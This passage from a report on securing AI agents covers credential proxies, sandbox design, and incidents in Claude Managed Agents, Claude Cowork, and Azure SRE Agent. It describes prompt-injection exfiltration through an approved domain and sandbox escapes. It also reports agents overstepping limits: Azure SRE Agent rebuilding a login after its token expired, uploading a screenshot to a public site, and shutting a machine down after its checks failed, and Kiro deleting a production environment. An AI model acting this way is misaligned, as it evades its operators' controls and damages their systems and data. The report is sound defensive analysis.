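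For other services, the customer puts the credential in a vault, an encrypted store outside the sandbox. When Claude calls a tool that uses the MCP standard, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and uses it to contact the service. The harness never receives the credential either, much as GitHub's gateway keeps tool credentials from its agents.

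At launch, the vault worked only for MCP tools, so an agent couldn't log in to a cloud provider with that provider's command-line program. *Managed Agents* warned developers not to get around this by putting a key in the prompt, where it would stay in the session's history. It suggested that the customer's own application hold the key and make the request for the agent.

Anthropic later extended the vault to environment variables, which many command-line programs use for their keys. In Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a manager at the software company Notion says this let Notion give its agents a command-line tool while meeting its security team's strict guidelines. Anthropic chose the testimonial, but it is relevant to the claim that useful agents need real access, because Notion could give its agents more access once they didn't have to hold the key.

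### One request through the proxy

Suppose an agent uses Notion's command-line tool to update a page. Based on Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the request would go as follows:

1. Before the session, the customer stores the Notion key in a vault, along with the name of an environment variable and the address where the key may be used.
2. When the session starts, the variable in the sandbox contains a meaningless placeholder.
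3. The agent runs the tool, which puts the placeholder in its request where the key would normally go.
4. The request leaves the sandbox. The proxy checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the real key.
5. Notion accepts the key and updates the page, and its reply goes back to the sandbox.

If a hijacked agent sends the placeholder to the attacker's server instead, the proxy doesn't replace it, so the attacker gets a string that is useless anywhere else.

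Other companies use the same method. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes Google's version, in which the agent gives GitHub's command-line tool a dummy token to satisfy its login check. Some proxies don't need a dummy token. In the example from ZenML's *Credential Proxy*, the agent sends a request to an internal wiki without a token, and the proxy recognises the address and adds one.

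The placeholder works only if the program sends the key unchanged. Some programs use the key to calculate a signature for each request, as Amazon's cloud service requires, and a signature made from a placeholder is invalid. Cloud keys are among the most valuable things an attacker can steal from a developer, so this is a serious gap. The customer can close it by having an MCP tool or an application make the request outside the sandbox.

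The substitution also covers only outgoing traffic. Some services accept a long-lived key and return a temporary token for the rest of the session. That token arrives in the sandbox, where the agent's code can read it. Anthropic recommends making the exchange outside the sandbox and putting the resulting token in the vault.

Another weakness is that the proxy inserts the key into both the headers and the body of a request unless the customer chooses otherwise. Most services expect the key in the headers. The body often contains text the agent has been working with, and Anthropic considers it the riskier place for the key.

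Web requests normally stay encrypted from the program to the service. Anthropic explains in its guide to deploying agents securely that a proxy of this kind therefore has to decrypt each request, add the credential and encrypt it again, and that the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. One proxy is easier to guard than hundreds of sandboxes, but an attacker who broke into it could get every key it handles.

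### What a hijacked agent loses and keeps

Like GitHub's proxy, Anthropic's does much more against theft than against misuse.

| What the attacker wants | Key in the sandbox | Key behind a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the key | Possible | Not possible |
| Use the key from another computer | Possible | Not possible |
| Use the key after the session ends | Possible until someone cancels it | Not possible |
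| Read, change or delete what the key permits during the session | Possible | Possible, unless the proxy blocks the request |

Ubl and Arora state the same limit in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (2026), although they work for Vercel, a hosting company that sells a credential proxy.

The benefit of keeping a key outside the sandbox depends on how quickly the harm happens. If a key is valid for 90 days and a session lasts an hour, a thief with a copy of the key has up to 90 days to use it, whereas a hijacked agent behind a proxy has one hour. The shorter time limit greatly reduces harm that builds up over time, such as a growing bill or a thief reading each new message as it arrives. It does almost nothing to protect a database that the agent can delete in a few seconds. An hour may also be enough to do something with lasting effects, such as giving another account access,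 if the key allows it.

The proxy also doesn't stop an agent from reading the private data that a key gives access to. KERNEL, a company that runs web browsers for agents, uses the vault to connect its own agent to databases of customers' usage and conversations. If someone hijacked that agent, the database key would be safe, but the agent could still read the conversations.

Customers can reduce the credentials the agent keeps. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the current task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens. An attacker who takes control can then use only the secrets provided for that task. Narrow scopes further limit misuse of those secrets, but they are not a reason to leave a token in the sandbox.

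The tools can also be narrower. Ubl and Arora give the example of a support agent helping one customer. If its tool takes a customer number, a hijacked agent can request anyone's records, because the agent fills in the number. They recommend a tool that the harness has already tied to that customer. The proxy can also log every request and restrict which parts of a service the agent may contact.

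Even without an attacker, an agent can use a credential on behalf of the wrong person. Managed Agents shares vaults across a workspace, so anyone there with an API key can attach a colleague's vault to a session. In hi120ki's example, Bob starts an agent with Alice's vault and can then read and edit her Notion pages, although he never sees her token. This is a confused deputy problem, because the proxy uses Alice's authority for Bob's request. hi120ki has published a separate interface that lets users register only their own credentials, but for it to work, the company must also keep ordinary users out of Anthropic's console.

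Pluto Security tested the service in April 2026 and confirmed that vault secrets stayed out of the sandbox, but found that the default settings gave agents all the built-in tools, automatic approval and open network access.

### When the customer runs the sandbox

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced an option for companies that don't want their files on Anthropic's machines. The harness stays with Anthropic, and the agent's code runs on the customer's own infrastructure or with a hosting company. Vercel and Cloudflare offer credential proxies for these sandboxes, and customers who use neither can build their own proxy.

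This option puts some secrets closer to the code. The customer runs a program called a worker, which needs a key to collect jobs from Anthropic and return the results. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, one key covers all the sessions in an environment, so Anthropic suggests a separate environment for each group of users who shouldn't trust one another. A job can also come with a secret that works only for its own session, which the customer may pass into that session's sandbox but nowhere else. Some credentials may therefore enter the sandbox, although a thief could do much less with a secret for one session than with a key for all of them.

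The same document describes a gap like the one in Antigravity. A customer can give an agent a read-only store of notes, which the worker copies into the sandbox. The built-in file tools block changes to the copy, but a shell command can change it, and the agent may read the altered notes later in the session. The original is safe because Anthropic's servers reject writes to it. Anthropic tells customers to turn off the shell if the copy must also stay unchanged.

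### Should the harness be inside or outside?

Developers have argued since early 2026 about whether the harness should share a sandbox with the agent's code. Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026) favors keeping them apart, and reports that within a few months OpenAI, Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and Amp released platforms that do so.

The main security argument for keeping the harness outside the sandbox is that harnesses often hold their own credentials, such as the key for the language model. Ubl and Arora point out that putting everything in one sandbox protects the company's other systems from the agent, but doesn't protect the harness from the code the agent writes. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends leaving authentication, billing, audit logs and human review with the harness, and giving the sandbox only narrow credentials. It describes running the harness inside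 the sandbox as convenient for prototypes.

Luzzardi notes in *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox* that the tradeoffs also differ between one engineer on a laptop and dozens who share an agent. A shared harness may act for all of them, so generated code that got into it would threaten more than one person's accounts.

Ubl and Arora rank four designs from least to most secure. In the first, nothing separates the agent's code from the secrets. The second adds a credential proxy. The third has no proxy but runs the harness and the generated code in separate environments, and the fourth combines that separation with a proxy. However, the third gives a hijacked agent less access than the fourth, because generated code can't use the credentials. The fourth is better only when that code has to log in to something.

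The case for keeping the harness inside the sandbox is that the harness is hard to trust. It is new software that changes quickly, and outside the sandbox it can do things that the agent's code can't. If the model can get the harness to do any of these things under certain conditions, a capable model or a patient attacker may discover those conditions. Inside the sandbox, the harness is subject to the sandbox's limits too, and no outside component can make an exception.

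Several of the earlier cases support this view. Claude Code's harness ran a project's hook before the user had agreed to trust the project, and Antigravity's file-search tool ran before Secure Mode's protections applied. Many products sandbox only shell commands. Hooks and the programs that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox and can be used to bypass it. NVIDIA therefore recommends sandboxing the whole coding tool.

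Credentials can stay outside the sandbox even when the harness runs inside it. Anthropic recommends this layout, with a credential proxy outside the sandbox, in its deployment guide for companies that host Claude Code themselves. In Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the harness outside the sandbox as well. It has also changed where the harness runs in a third product, Claude Cowork.

With a proxy in place, the choice between putting the harness inside or outside the sandbox depends mostly on which failure would be worse. Hijacked code that shares a sandbox with the harness can interfere with the harness's rules and records, but it is still confined. If the harness is outside, the code can't interfere with it directly, but a flaw in the harness may let an attacker do whatever the harness can do. An outside harness is therefore safest when it has little authority. The one in Managed Agents never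 receives the credentials in the vault, and it runs on a server instead of a computer that holds the user's files.

### The external sandbox on a developer's computer

A harness on a laptop usually has far more authority, because it runs with all the rights of the person who started it. In November 2026, Willison and Prime Radiant, an AI research lab, released tools for setting up an external sandbox on a single computer, with the harness outside it. Willison particularly wanted to try local models without worrying that a mistake or a prompt injection would damage his machine.

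They released three sandbox servers that isolate code in different ways but accept the same requests. A developer can configure Pi, Claude Code or Codex to send code to any of them, which lets the developer switch sandboxes without changing the agent. The servers include an optional proxy that limits which sites the code can contact and can replace a placeholder with a real credential. Developers can edit the proxy's rules while the sandbox is running.

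This lets someone working alone use much of the Managed Agents design, and it addresses part of Zechner's case against guards. Pi's agent can keep an unrestricted shell, but the shell now runs in an environment that contains few of the user's files and none of the keys.

The harness still has all the user's rights, so the objection to outside harnesses fully applies. The sandbox confines only the code that the harness sends there, so the developer has to check where each tool runs, and check again whenever an update adds a tool.

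## Claude Cowork: data that left through an approved domain

Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released as a preview in January 2026, is an agent for general office work that reads and edits the user's files and runs code. Anthropic built it for people who, unlike developers who set up their own sandboxes, mostly can't check what a sandbox confines. Cowork's sandbox was stricter than Claude Code's, but two days after the launch, PromptArmor showed that an attacker could still get a user's documents out without breaching it.

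### A virtual machine with one folder in it

Claude Code's first safeguard was a user who could read a shell command before approving it. Anthropic decided that office workers needed an always-on boundary that didn't depend on their judging commands. The first version of Cowork therefore ran the whole agent, including its harness, in a virtual machine on the user's computer. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the real computer (the host).

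By Anthropic's account, the virtual machine could access only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder on the host. Users can share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. Their credentials stayed in the host's keychain, the operating system's encrypted password store. The virtual machine held only a session token, which had narrower rights than the user's login and could be revoked without affecting it. An allow-list restricted which sites the agent's code could contact. Unlike Claude Code, Cowork had no process outside the virtual machine with the authority to run a command unconfined.

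### An upload to Anthropic

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a demonstration in which a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file of the kind people find online. Without asking the user for approval, Cowork follows instructions hidden in the file and uploads one of the user's documents, which includes financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account.

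The allow-list had to include Anthropic's address because Cowork can't work without contacting Claude. Anthropic's other customers use the same address and can store files there. The proxy that enforced the list checked the upload's destination and let it through. The hidden instructions supplied a key to the attacker's account, so the theft needed none of the user's credentials. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

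The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5 to leak customer records by the same route, even though Opus 4.5 resists prompt injection better.

Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness to Anthropic in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says that Anthropic acknowledged the report without fixing the flaw. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025 but names Claude Code as the affected product. After PromptArmor published its findings, Anthropic said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*).

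### What an allow-list permits

Anthropic had thought of the allow-list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests thinking of the list as a "capability grant", because permitting an address permits everything the agent can do there. If F(d) is the set of functions available at address d, a list of n addresses gives the agent

F(d₁) ∪ F(d₂) ∪ … ∪ F(dₙ).

An administrator who approves ten addresses with 50 functions each allows 500 functions, many of which work with any customer's account. Cowork's proxy checked only a request's destination, not which function it called or which account it used.

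This problem is harder to fix than the one in Antigravity. Google could have removed the logging site from Antigravity's list, but Anthropic couldn't remove its own address from Cowork's. The case also supports Zechner's remark, made without an example, that attackers can get around a list of approved domains.

What an address permits can change after someone approves it. Willison describes a Salesforce agent that could load images only from trusted addresses. Salesforce had let the registration of one address expire, so researchers registered it and received data about sales leads. He also describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which is separate from Claude Cowork. Its agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images from outside sites, so opening one could leak data.

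### Tying traffic to the session

Anthropic fixed the January flaw by adding a proxy that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's own address and passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's session token. The proxy rejects requests that use an attacker's key, and it also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf.

The credential proxies in GitHub's and Anthropic's other services prevent the owner's key from leaking, whereas this one blocks requests from inside the sandbox that use an attacker's key. A proxy that only supplied the right credentials would not block them. The flaw resembles Hardy's confused deputy because Anthropic's address accepted requests on behalf of either the user or the attacker, and a rule that checked only the destination could not distinguish them.

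Anthropic put the new proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But the proxy shares that machine with the code it restricts, so it may fail if the code takes full control. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the security firm Armadin gained full control inside Cowork's sandbox and used a second flaw to remove its network restrictions. Anthropic didn't consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer. This is a fair objection, since such an attacker can often read the user's files directly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the newer cloud version of Cowork runs the proxy outside the sandbox, which can't reconfigure or bypass it.

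The fix works because Anthropic both issues the session token and runs the service that receives it. A company that allows a third-party file-sharing site would need a proxy that can distinguish the company's account on that site from other accounts.

Anthropic might also have been able to block the code's access to the address when it later moved the harness out of the virtual machine. The harness still has to contact Claude, but a script that sorts invoices usually doesn't. However, according to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, code in the version for US government agencies can reach the service's own address even if the administrator leaves the allow-list empty.

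### Documents are harder to withhold than keys

Cowork's design did protect the user's credentials. But the stolen document was in the folder because the user wanted Claude to work on it.

Suppose that losing an employee's keys would cost a company $1 million and losing the documents in a shared folder would cost $200,000. Keeping the keys out of the sandbox reduces the possible damage from $1.2 million to $200,000, and no further work on credentials can reduce it below that. Stolen documents are also harder to deal with than stolen keys, because the owner can cancel a key but can't make a loan application secret again.

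Limiting reach therefore helps an office agent less than a coding agent, which can often do its job without production keys. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* acknowledges that isolation restricts where the code runs but "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". The remaining options are to share fewer files, permit fewer functions, or block outside traffic.

Users can limit what Claude can reach by sharing fewer files. Anthropic advises them to give Claude a dedicated working folder and to avoid sharing sensitive files such as financial documents. In the government version, attaching a folder makes everything in it available to the sandbox, while attaching a single file gives read-only access to that file. Someone who wants a summary of three contracts can attach only those three instead of a folder that also holds 300 others.

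This advice doesn't help someone using Cowork to compare loan estimates. PromptArmor also objects that Anthropic told users to avoid sharing sensitive files while encouraging them to let Cowork organise their desktops, where many people keep such files.

Administrators of the government version can allow a tool, block it, or require approval for each use. For Microsoft 365, some actions that are hard to undo, such as sending mail, always require approval. These settings are more precise than an allow-list of addresses because they apply to the agent's actions.

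Network restrictions have to cover every route, though. In ordinary Cowork, they don't apply to web search, the web page fetching tool, or connectors, which link Claude to outside services. In the government version, Anthropic applies the list to page fetching, but still not to search or connectors. Cowork can also operate the user's own applications by clicking and typing, with no sandbox in between.

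A separate rule limits the page-fetching tool to search results and addresses the user has shared. Willison describes an earlier version of the tool, in Claude's chat product, that could also follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul showed that although the tool could only read pages, a hostile site could use this exception to learn a user's name, home city and employer from which pages the tool opened. Anthropic then removed the exception.

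OpenAI announced a setting called Lockdown Mode in February 2026 and began rolling it out to personal ChatGPT accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It also turns off agent mode and deep research, and prevents ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. Users can still upload files themselves.

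Hidden instructions can still reach the model and spoil its answer, but the design leaves fewer ways to send data out. Willison approves of it because its restrictions don't depend on an AI system that an attacker might also fool. He also says the setting's existence implies that ordinary ChatGPT lacks robust protection against a determined attacker.

Lockdown Mode also shows how restrictions make an agent less useful, since turning off agent mode removes much of what an agent is for. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* states that it doesn't affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent, which supports the argument that useful agents need real access. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, considers the loss of functionality worthwhile for people at elevated risk because of who they are or what data they handle.

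Cowork offers a less drastic version. In enterprise customers' cloud sessions, the agent's code has no network access by default, but it can still analyse a spreadsheet or reformat a report. The agent can reach outside services only through the connectors and web tools that its owners leave on.

Neither company's setting blocks every way for data to leave. In workplaces that manage their own ChatGPT accounts, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps, and OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything an attacker might see. A limit at the edge of the provider's network isn't always enough either. In the Cowork demonstration, the document went to Anthropic's own servers, where the attacker could open it from another account.

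### Moving the harness twice

The sealed virtual machine was also unreliable. Because the harness ran inside it, any failure during startup made Cowork unusable, and Claude couldn't help diagnose the problem. Anthropic moved the harness onto the host but kept the agent's code in the virtual machine.

This made failures less disruptive. In September 2026, a Windows update stopped Cowork from running local commands, but most users could still chat and edit files, according to the status notice reproduced in Pulsetic's *Degraded functionality for Claude Cowork on Windows* (2026).

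The virtual machine still confines the agent's code, so Anthropic says the move had little effect on security. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* lists file reading and writing, page fetching and local MCP servers among the things that now run on the host, where the application's own permission system controls them. The virtual machine no longer limits the damage from a mistake in the file tools, so the harness has to prevent such mistakes with the kind of rule that failed in Antigravity.

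Anthropic moved the MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit there, they broke when it was updated, and some needed to communicate with a database on the host. Outside the virtual machine, the servers have the same permissions as any other program the user runs.

In July 2026, Anthropic made cloud sessions the default, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026). The harness and the agent's code now share a sandbox again, this time on Anthropic's servers.

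| Version | Harness | Agent's code | Where an escape from the sandbox could lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First local version | In the virtual machine | In the same virtual machine | The user's computer |
| Later local version | On the user's computer | In a virtual machine | The user's computer |
| Cloud | In a sandbox at Anthropic | In the same sandbox | Anthropic's systems |

The cloud version protects the user's computer better. The sandbox holds only tokens that expire within hours, and the tokens for connectors never enter it. Claude reaches local files through the desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. But Anthropic's servers now process the local files that Claude opens, which may rule out the cloud version for people whose work has to stay on their own machines. Cowork can also keep working when the user is away and can't stop it.

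### Security software that can't see inside

Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to check for signs of an attack. This software normally inspects the programs running on the computer, but it can't inspect what runs inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears as a single process. Anthropic learned this when corporate security teams asked why their tools couldn't show what Claude was doing. The software can't monitor the cloud version either, because its sessions don't run on the company's computers.

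Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but concedes that reading them afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. Cowork's activity was at first missing from Anthropic's separate audit logs and from the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of how employees use Claude. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warned that if someone picked the wrong folder, the agent could process student records with no audit trail. Since August 26, the Compliance API has provided full transcripts of Cowork sessions, though Harmonic Security noted in September that they were still missing from the audit log.

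A leak can do more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. A hijacked agent that leaks ten documents a day will have leaked 20 after two days and about 600 after two months. Even then, the company may not be able to spot the leak in its logs, because the theft can look like any other authorised request. The January upload, for example, went to an address that Cowork contacts all the time.

### Did the standard components hold?

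In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that the widely used components in its products, including hypervisors and container software, had held, while the parts it had built around them, such as the allow-list proxy, had failed. It advised other developers to be wary of custom components.

The proxy is a weak example because it correctly applied the rule Anthropic had given it. Anthropic had misjudged what could be done through its own address, and a well-tested commercial proxy with the same list of approved domains would have passed the same upload.

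Two other flaws fit the claim better. *CVE-2026-44470* (2026), a vulnerability record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in the Windows service that runs Cowork's virtual machine. The service had the highest privileges on the computer but didn't check a folder properly before creating files, so an ordinary local user might have gained those privileges. Anthropic has fixed this flaw. *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, reports that several versions of the Mac app started the virtual machine without checking whether anyone had altered its disk image. Both flaws were in Anthropic's own software, and only an attacker who could already run code on the computer could exploit them.

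Two months after Anthropic made its claim, researchers at Accomplish AI got Cowork's agent out of its local virtual machine on a Mac, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. They combined a flaw in the Linux kernel with a file share that exposed far more of the host than the chosen folder. The Linux kernel is a standard component, and another standard component failed when models in an OpenAI evaluation breached the AI company Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI disclosed that same month.

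The Accomplish AI case still partly supports Anthropic. The kernel flaw gave the agent control of only the virtual machine, and the file share let it reach the rest of the Mac, including the user's credentials. With a narrower share, the same flaw would have done much less damage. Anthropic classified the report as "informative" and released no specific fix, according to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*. The researchers advise people who still run Cowork locally to restrict what the virtual machine shares with the host.

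## Azure SRE Agent: authority over production systems

An agent that repairs live systems has to be able to change them, while an office agent can do useful work with a few files and no network. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent to repair services that run on its Azure cloud. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. When a service fails, the agent reads logs, looks for the cause, and can restart a machine or add capacity.

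In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), the Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe what they learned from a year with Azure SRE Agent in production. They use narrow scopes, short-lived credentials and human approval, and find that all three help, but conclude that restriction is "only half the answer". Their main complaint is that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is "still operating the system one click at a time", so the agent saves little work.

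### Four mistakes without an attacker

Microsoft redesigned the agent after four incidents, none of which involved an attacker. In an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired, so the agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login process, got a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials for later use. This weakens the case for short-lived credentials, because the agent worked around the expiry.

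Another time, the agent had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. It also found a credential that a customer had left in a repository, repeated it in its report, and stored a copy in its memory with a reminder not to use it.

The remaining incident is the hardest to prevent through least privilege. The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent relied on its memory of a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. It was authorized to shut the machine down, so a narrower permission would have prevented the mistake only by preventing the agent from doing its job.

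### Controls outside the agent's reach

The harness, the credentials and the agent's code originally shared a machine. Microsoft now runs the code in a small virtual machine with its own kernel and keeps the harness outside. The agent can still start any process and edit any file inside the virtual machine, but it can't read or change the harness. The network boundary blocks all traffic that Microsoft hasn't approved, such as an attempt to upload a screenshot to an unknown website.

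When a tool in the sandbox needs to log in, it gets a meaningless handle that works like Anthropic's placeholders but is more restricted. Each handle is valid for one request within one tool call, to one destination, for one operation. For example, a handle for pushing changes to one branch of a repository can't change the repository's settings or reach a different repository.

Microsoft says in its product documentation that this design makes credential theft "structurally impossible". That claim is too strong, because a permitted command can return a secret as ordinary data, for example when the agent looks up a database's connection details. Microsoft's engineers acknowledge this and are testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it. The documentation is also unclear about the handles. Microsoft says there that tool code never works with tokens directly,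 but also that a separate service issues a short-lived token to each tool's process, where other code might be able to read it.

These controls would probably have prevented the GitHub and screenshot incidents, and the filter might have caught the customer's credential. None of them would have kept the virtual machine running. To do that, Microsoft needs a way to decide whether a permitted action is a good idea.

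Azure SRE Agent can currently read production systems without asking, must wait for approval before changing anything, and can't delete. The engineers consider this rule safe but crude because it treats every change alike. Restarting a server that everything else depends on may cause an outage, yet it requires the same approval as a routine restart of a spare test machine. They are building a separate guard that scores each action on what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current. Low-risk actions will proceed without approval, and the rest will wait for a person.

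This guard is a form of hardening, and the engineers call it the least settled part of the design. Most of the other half of their answer still limits what the agent can reach, but enforces those limits outside the agent's environment.

The shutdown case may not need a guard that weighs evidence, because ordinary code could refuse any shutdown unless all five checks had passed. But somebody has to write such a rule for each procedure, and an agent is most useful for problems that have no written procedure.

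Microsoft still finds gaps in its controls. One that it recently closed let the agent carry out a blocked action through a channel the control didn't cover, much as Antigravity's agent read a protected file through the shell. Another let an MCP server change what its tools did after Microsoft had approved them.

### Whose authority the agent uses

One Azure SRE Agent often serves a whole team, whose members have different rights. A junior employee could ask the agent for something they aren't allowed to do themselves, or teach it a habit that later affects an administrator's session. Both would make the agent a confused deputy. Microsoft's rule is that

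rights(session) ⊆ rights(caller),

so the environment can narrow the caller's authority, but the agent can never widen it. The caller's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available before the model starts reasoning.

The product's permission settings are less precise than this rule. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, every agent has its own standing identity in Azure. The customer chooses either a Reader level, for diagnosis only, or a Privileged level, which lets the agent make changes throughout the resource groups the customer selects. Microsoft warns in its setup guide that customers can remove whole resource groups but not individual permissions. A customer who wants the agent to restart one machine may therefore have to give it rights over similar machines in the same group.

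If the agent's identity lacks a permission, an administrator can approve the use of their own rights for that operation. If the identity already has the permission, the agent uses it, including in an ordinary chat. A junior employee's ability to borrow the agent's rights therefore seems to depend on the product's own roles and approval rules, not on the employee's Azure permissions. Customers can also choose Autonomous mode, in which the agent makes changes under its own identity without the approval that Review mode requires.

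### Why the minimum is hard to name in advance

Suppose someone reports that a shop's checkout page is slow. The cause could be the web server, the database, the network or yesterday's code change. Fixing each one requires different access, and the agent has to investigate before it knows which access it needs.

A policy written in advance has to cover every case. If incident type i needs the permissions Nᵢ, a fixed policy for k types must include

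N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ.

With 50 types of incident that each need four different permissions, the agent holds 200 permissions at all times, 196 of which are unnecessary in any one incident. A narrower policy would prevent the agent from fixing some of the problems it was bought to fix.

The alternative is to add permissions as the agent turns out to need them, but by then it may have read an attacker's text. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest writing the policies in a formal language, so that engineers can work out how each new rule changes the agent's overall privileges. Engineers would still have to judge whether the task justifies the added access.

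Agents also tend to keep permissions they no longer need, because nobody notices an unnecessary permission, whereas a missing one stops the work and is soon granted. General advice from Microsoft (2026) is to give each agent a stable identity with a named owner and to put time limits on its permissions, so that it receives a narrow permission when it needs one (just-in-time elevation) and loses it soon afterwards. The stable identity makes it easier to find out later what the agent did and under whose authority.

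An agent that needs a permission for half an hour a week would then hold it for 1/336 of the time. This protects well against an attacker who takes over the agent at a random moment, but much less against instructions planted in a log file, because the agent is most likely to read the file during an incident, when it has its extra permissions.

### "Lingering Authority"

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested what happens when a coding agent loses each extra permission as soon as the reason for it ends. His system, Portico, checks every tool call against a written contract for the task. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request, what is always forbidden, and which events end a temporary permission.

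In the main example, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another. It starts with access to the first file, its test, and the command that runs the test. When it requests the second file, Portico finds a matching rule in the contract and issues separate handles for reading and writing that file. If it requests the project's packaging notes, Portico refuses because no rule allows it. Once the tests pass, Portico cancels the handles for the second file.

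The agent can't extend a permission by arguing for it. Portico acts only on trusted events, such as the result of a test that it launched itself or a decision by an authenticated person. After a permission α ends, its handle must be useless on every later turn:

α ∉ Vₜ for all t ≥ c,

where Vₜ is the set of permissions the agent can use on turn t, and c is the first turn after Portico processes the closing event. To use the file again, the agent needs a new permission and a new reason.

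The threat model assumes that an attacker can influence the agent through ordinary material, such as project files, issue text, tool descriptions and misleading tool output. It excludes attackers who break the sandbox or bypass Portico's checks. Portico also can't determine everything a program will do from the command that starts it, so an agent with a shell still needs a sandbox underneath.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never revoked them.

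| Test | Permissions cancelled | Permissions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reread a file after its permission should have ended | 0 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| Agent, told to reuse an old permission, changed files or Git data or used the network | 0 of 6 cases | 6 of 6 cases |
| Tasks completed in additional tests on real projects | 31 of 42 | 42 of 42 |

The first two rows are close to what the design guarantees, since a system that cancels permissions will refuse to honour them. They confirm that the mechanism works, but as Santos-Grueiro notes, these tests don't estimate how often an attacker would exploit a leftover permission in practice.

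Other tests, mainly using the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, compared Portico with more familiar controls. In 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, agents broke the contract in every run with full access, 82% of runs with a fixed allow-list, 86% with a coarse sandbox, and none with Portico. But the same contract determined both what Portico blocked and what counted as a violation, so the result shows that Portico enforced the contract, not that a real developer would write a good one. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts take to write.

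On coding tasks that needed temporary access, agents finished considerably fewer runs under Portico (161 of 185) than under the allow-list or the coarse sandbox (180 of 185 with each). When agents under Portico couldn't request more than their starting permissions, the completion rate fell to 21%, so requests recovered most of the lost work. Agents with the allow-list went outside the task's scope in about 8% of runs, so some of their extra successes came from access they shouldn't have used.

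The gap on real projects, 31 tasks against 42, arose because contracts ended a permission too early or offered no way to get it back, and agents didn't ask again. An unfinished task is easier to notice than a leftover permission, but a developer who sees a quarter of tasks fail will probably loosen the contracts. In a separate run on 14 tasks from real projects, agents finished every task without a forbidden action under all six setups, including full access. Revocation protects against the occasional forbidden action, so it may bring no visible benefit on an ordinary day.

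Blocking the use of an expired permission seems to matter more than hiding it from the model. When the model could see a wide range of possible actions but Portico checked each one before it ran, no forbidden action got through. The model attempted more forbidden actions in one set of tests (84 against 67) and fewer in another (39 against 48).

Microsoft's single-use handles are even shorter-lived than Portico's permissions, which last for a whole stage of a task. But Azure SRE Agent keeps its own identity and can request another handle a moment later. Short-lived permissions limit an agent only if something other than the agent decides whether to renew them. Cloud credentials also need protection while they are valid. In September 2026, *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reported that security researchers were able to reach an agent's temporary cloud credentials from its code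 environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, through flaws that AWS has since fixed.

### An agent with an engineer's rights

In December 2025, an AWS tool that shows customers what they are spending went down after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. Four people told the Financial Times that the outage lasted 13 hours and that the agent had decided to delete and rebuild the tool's environment, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

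Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. It blames user error, in this case a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

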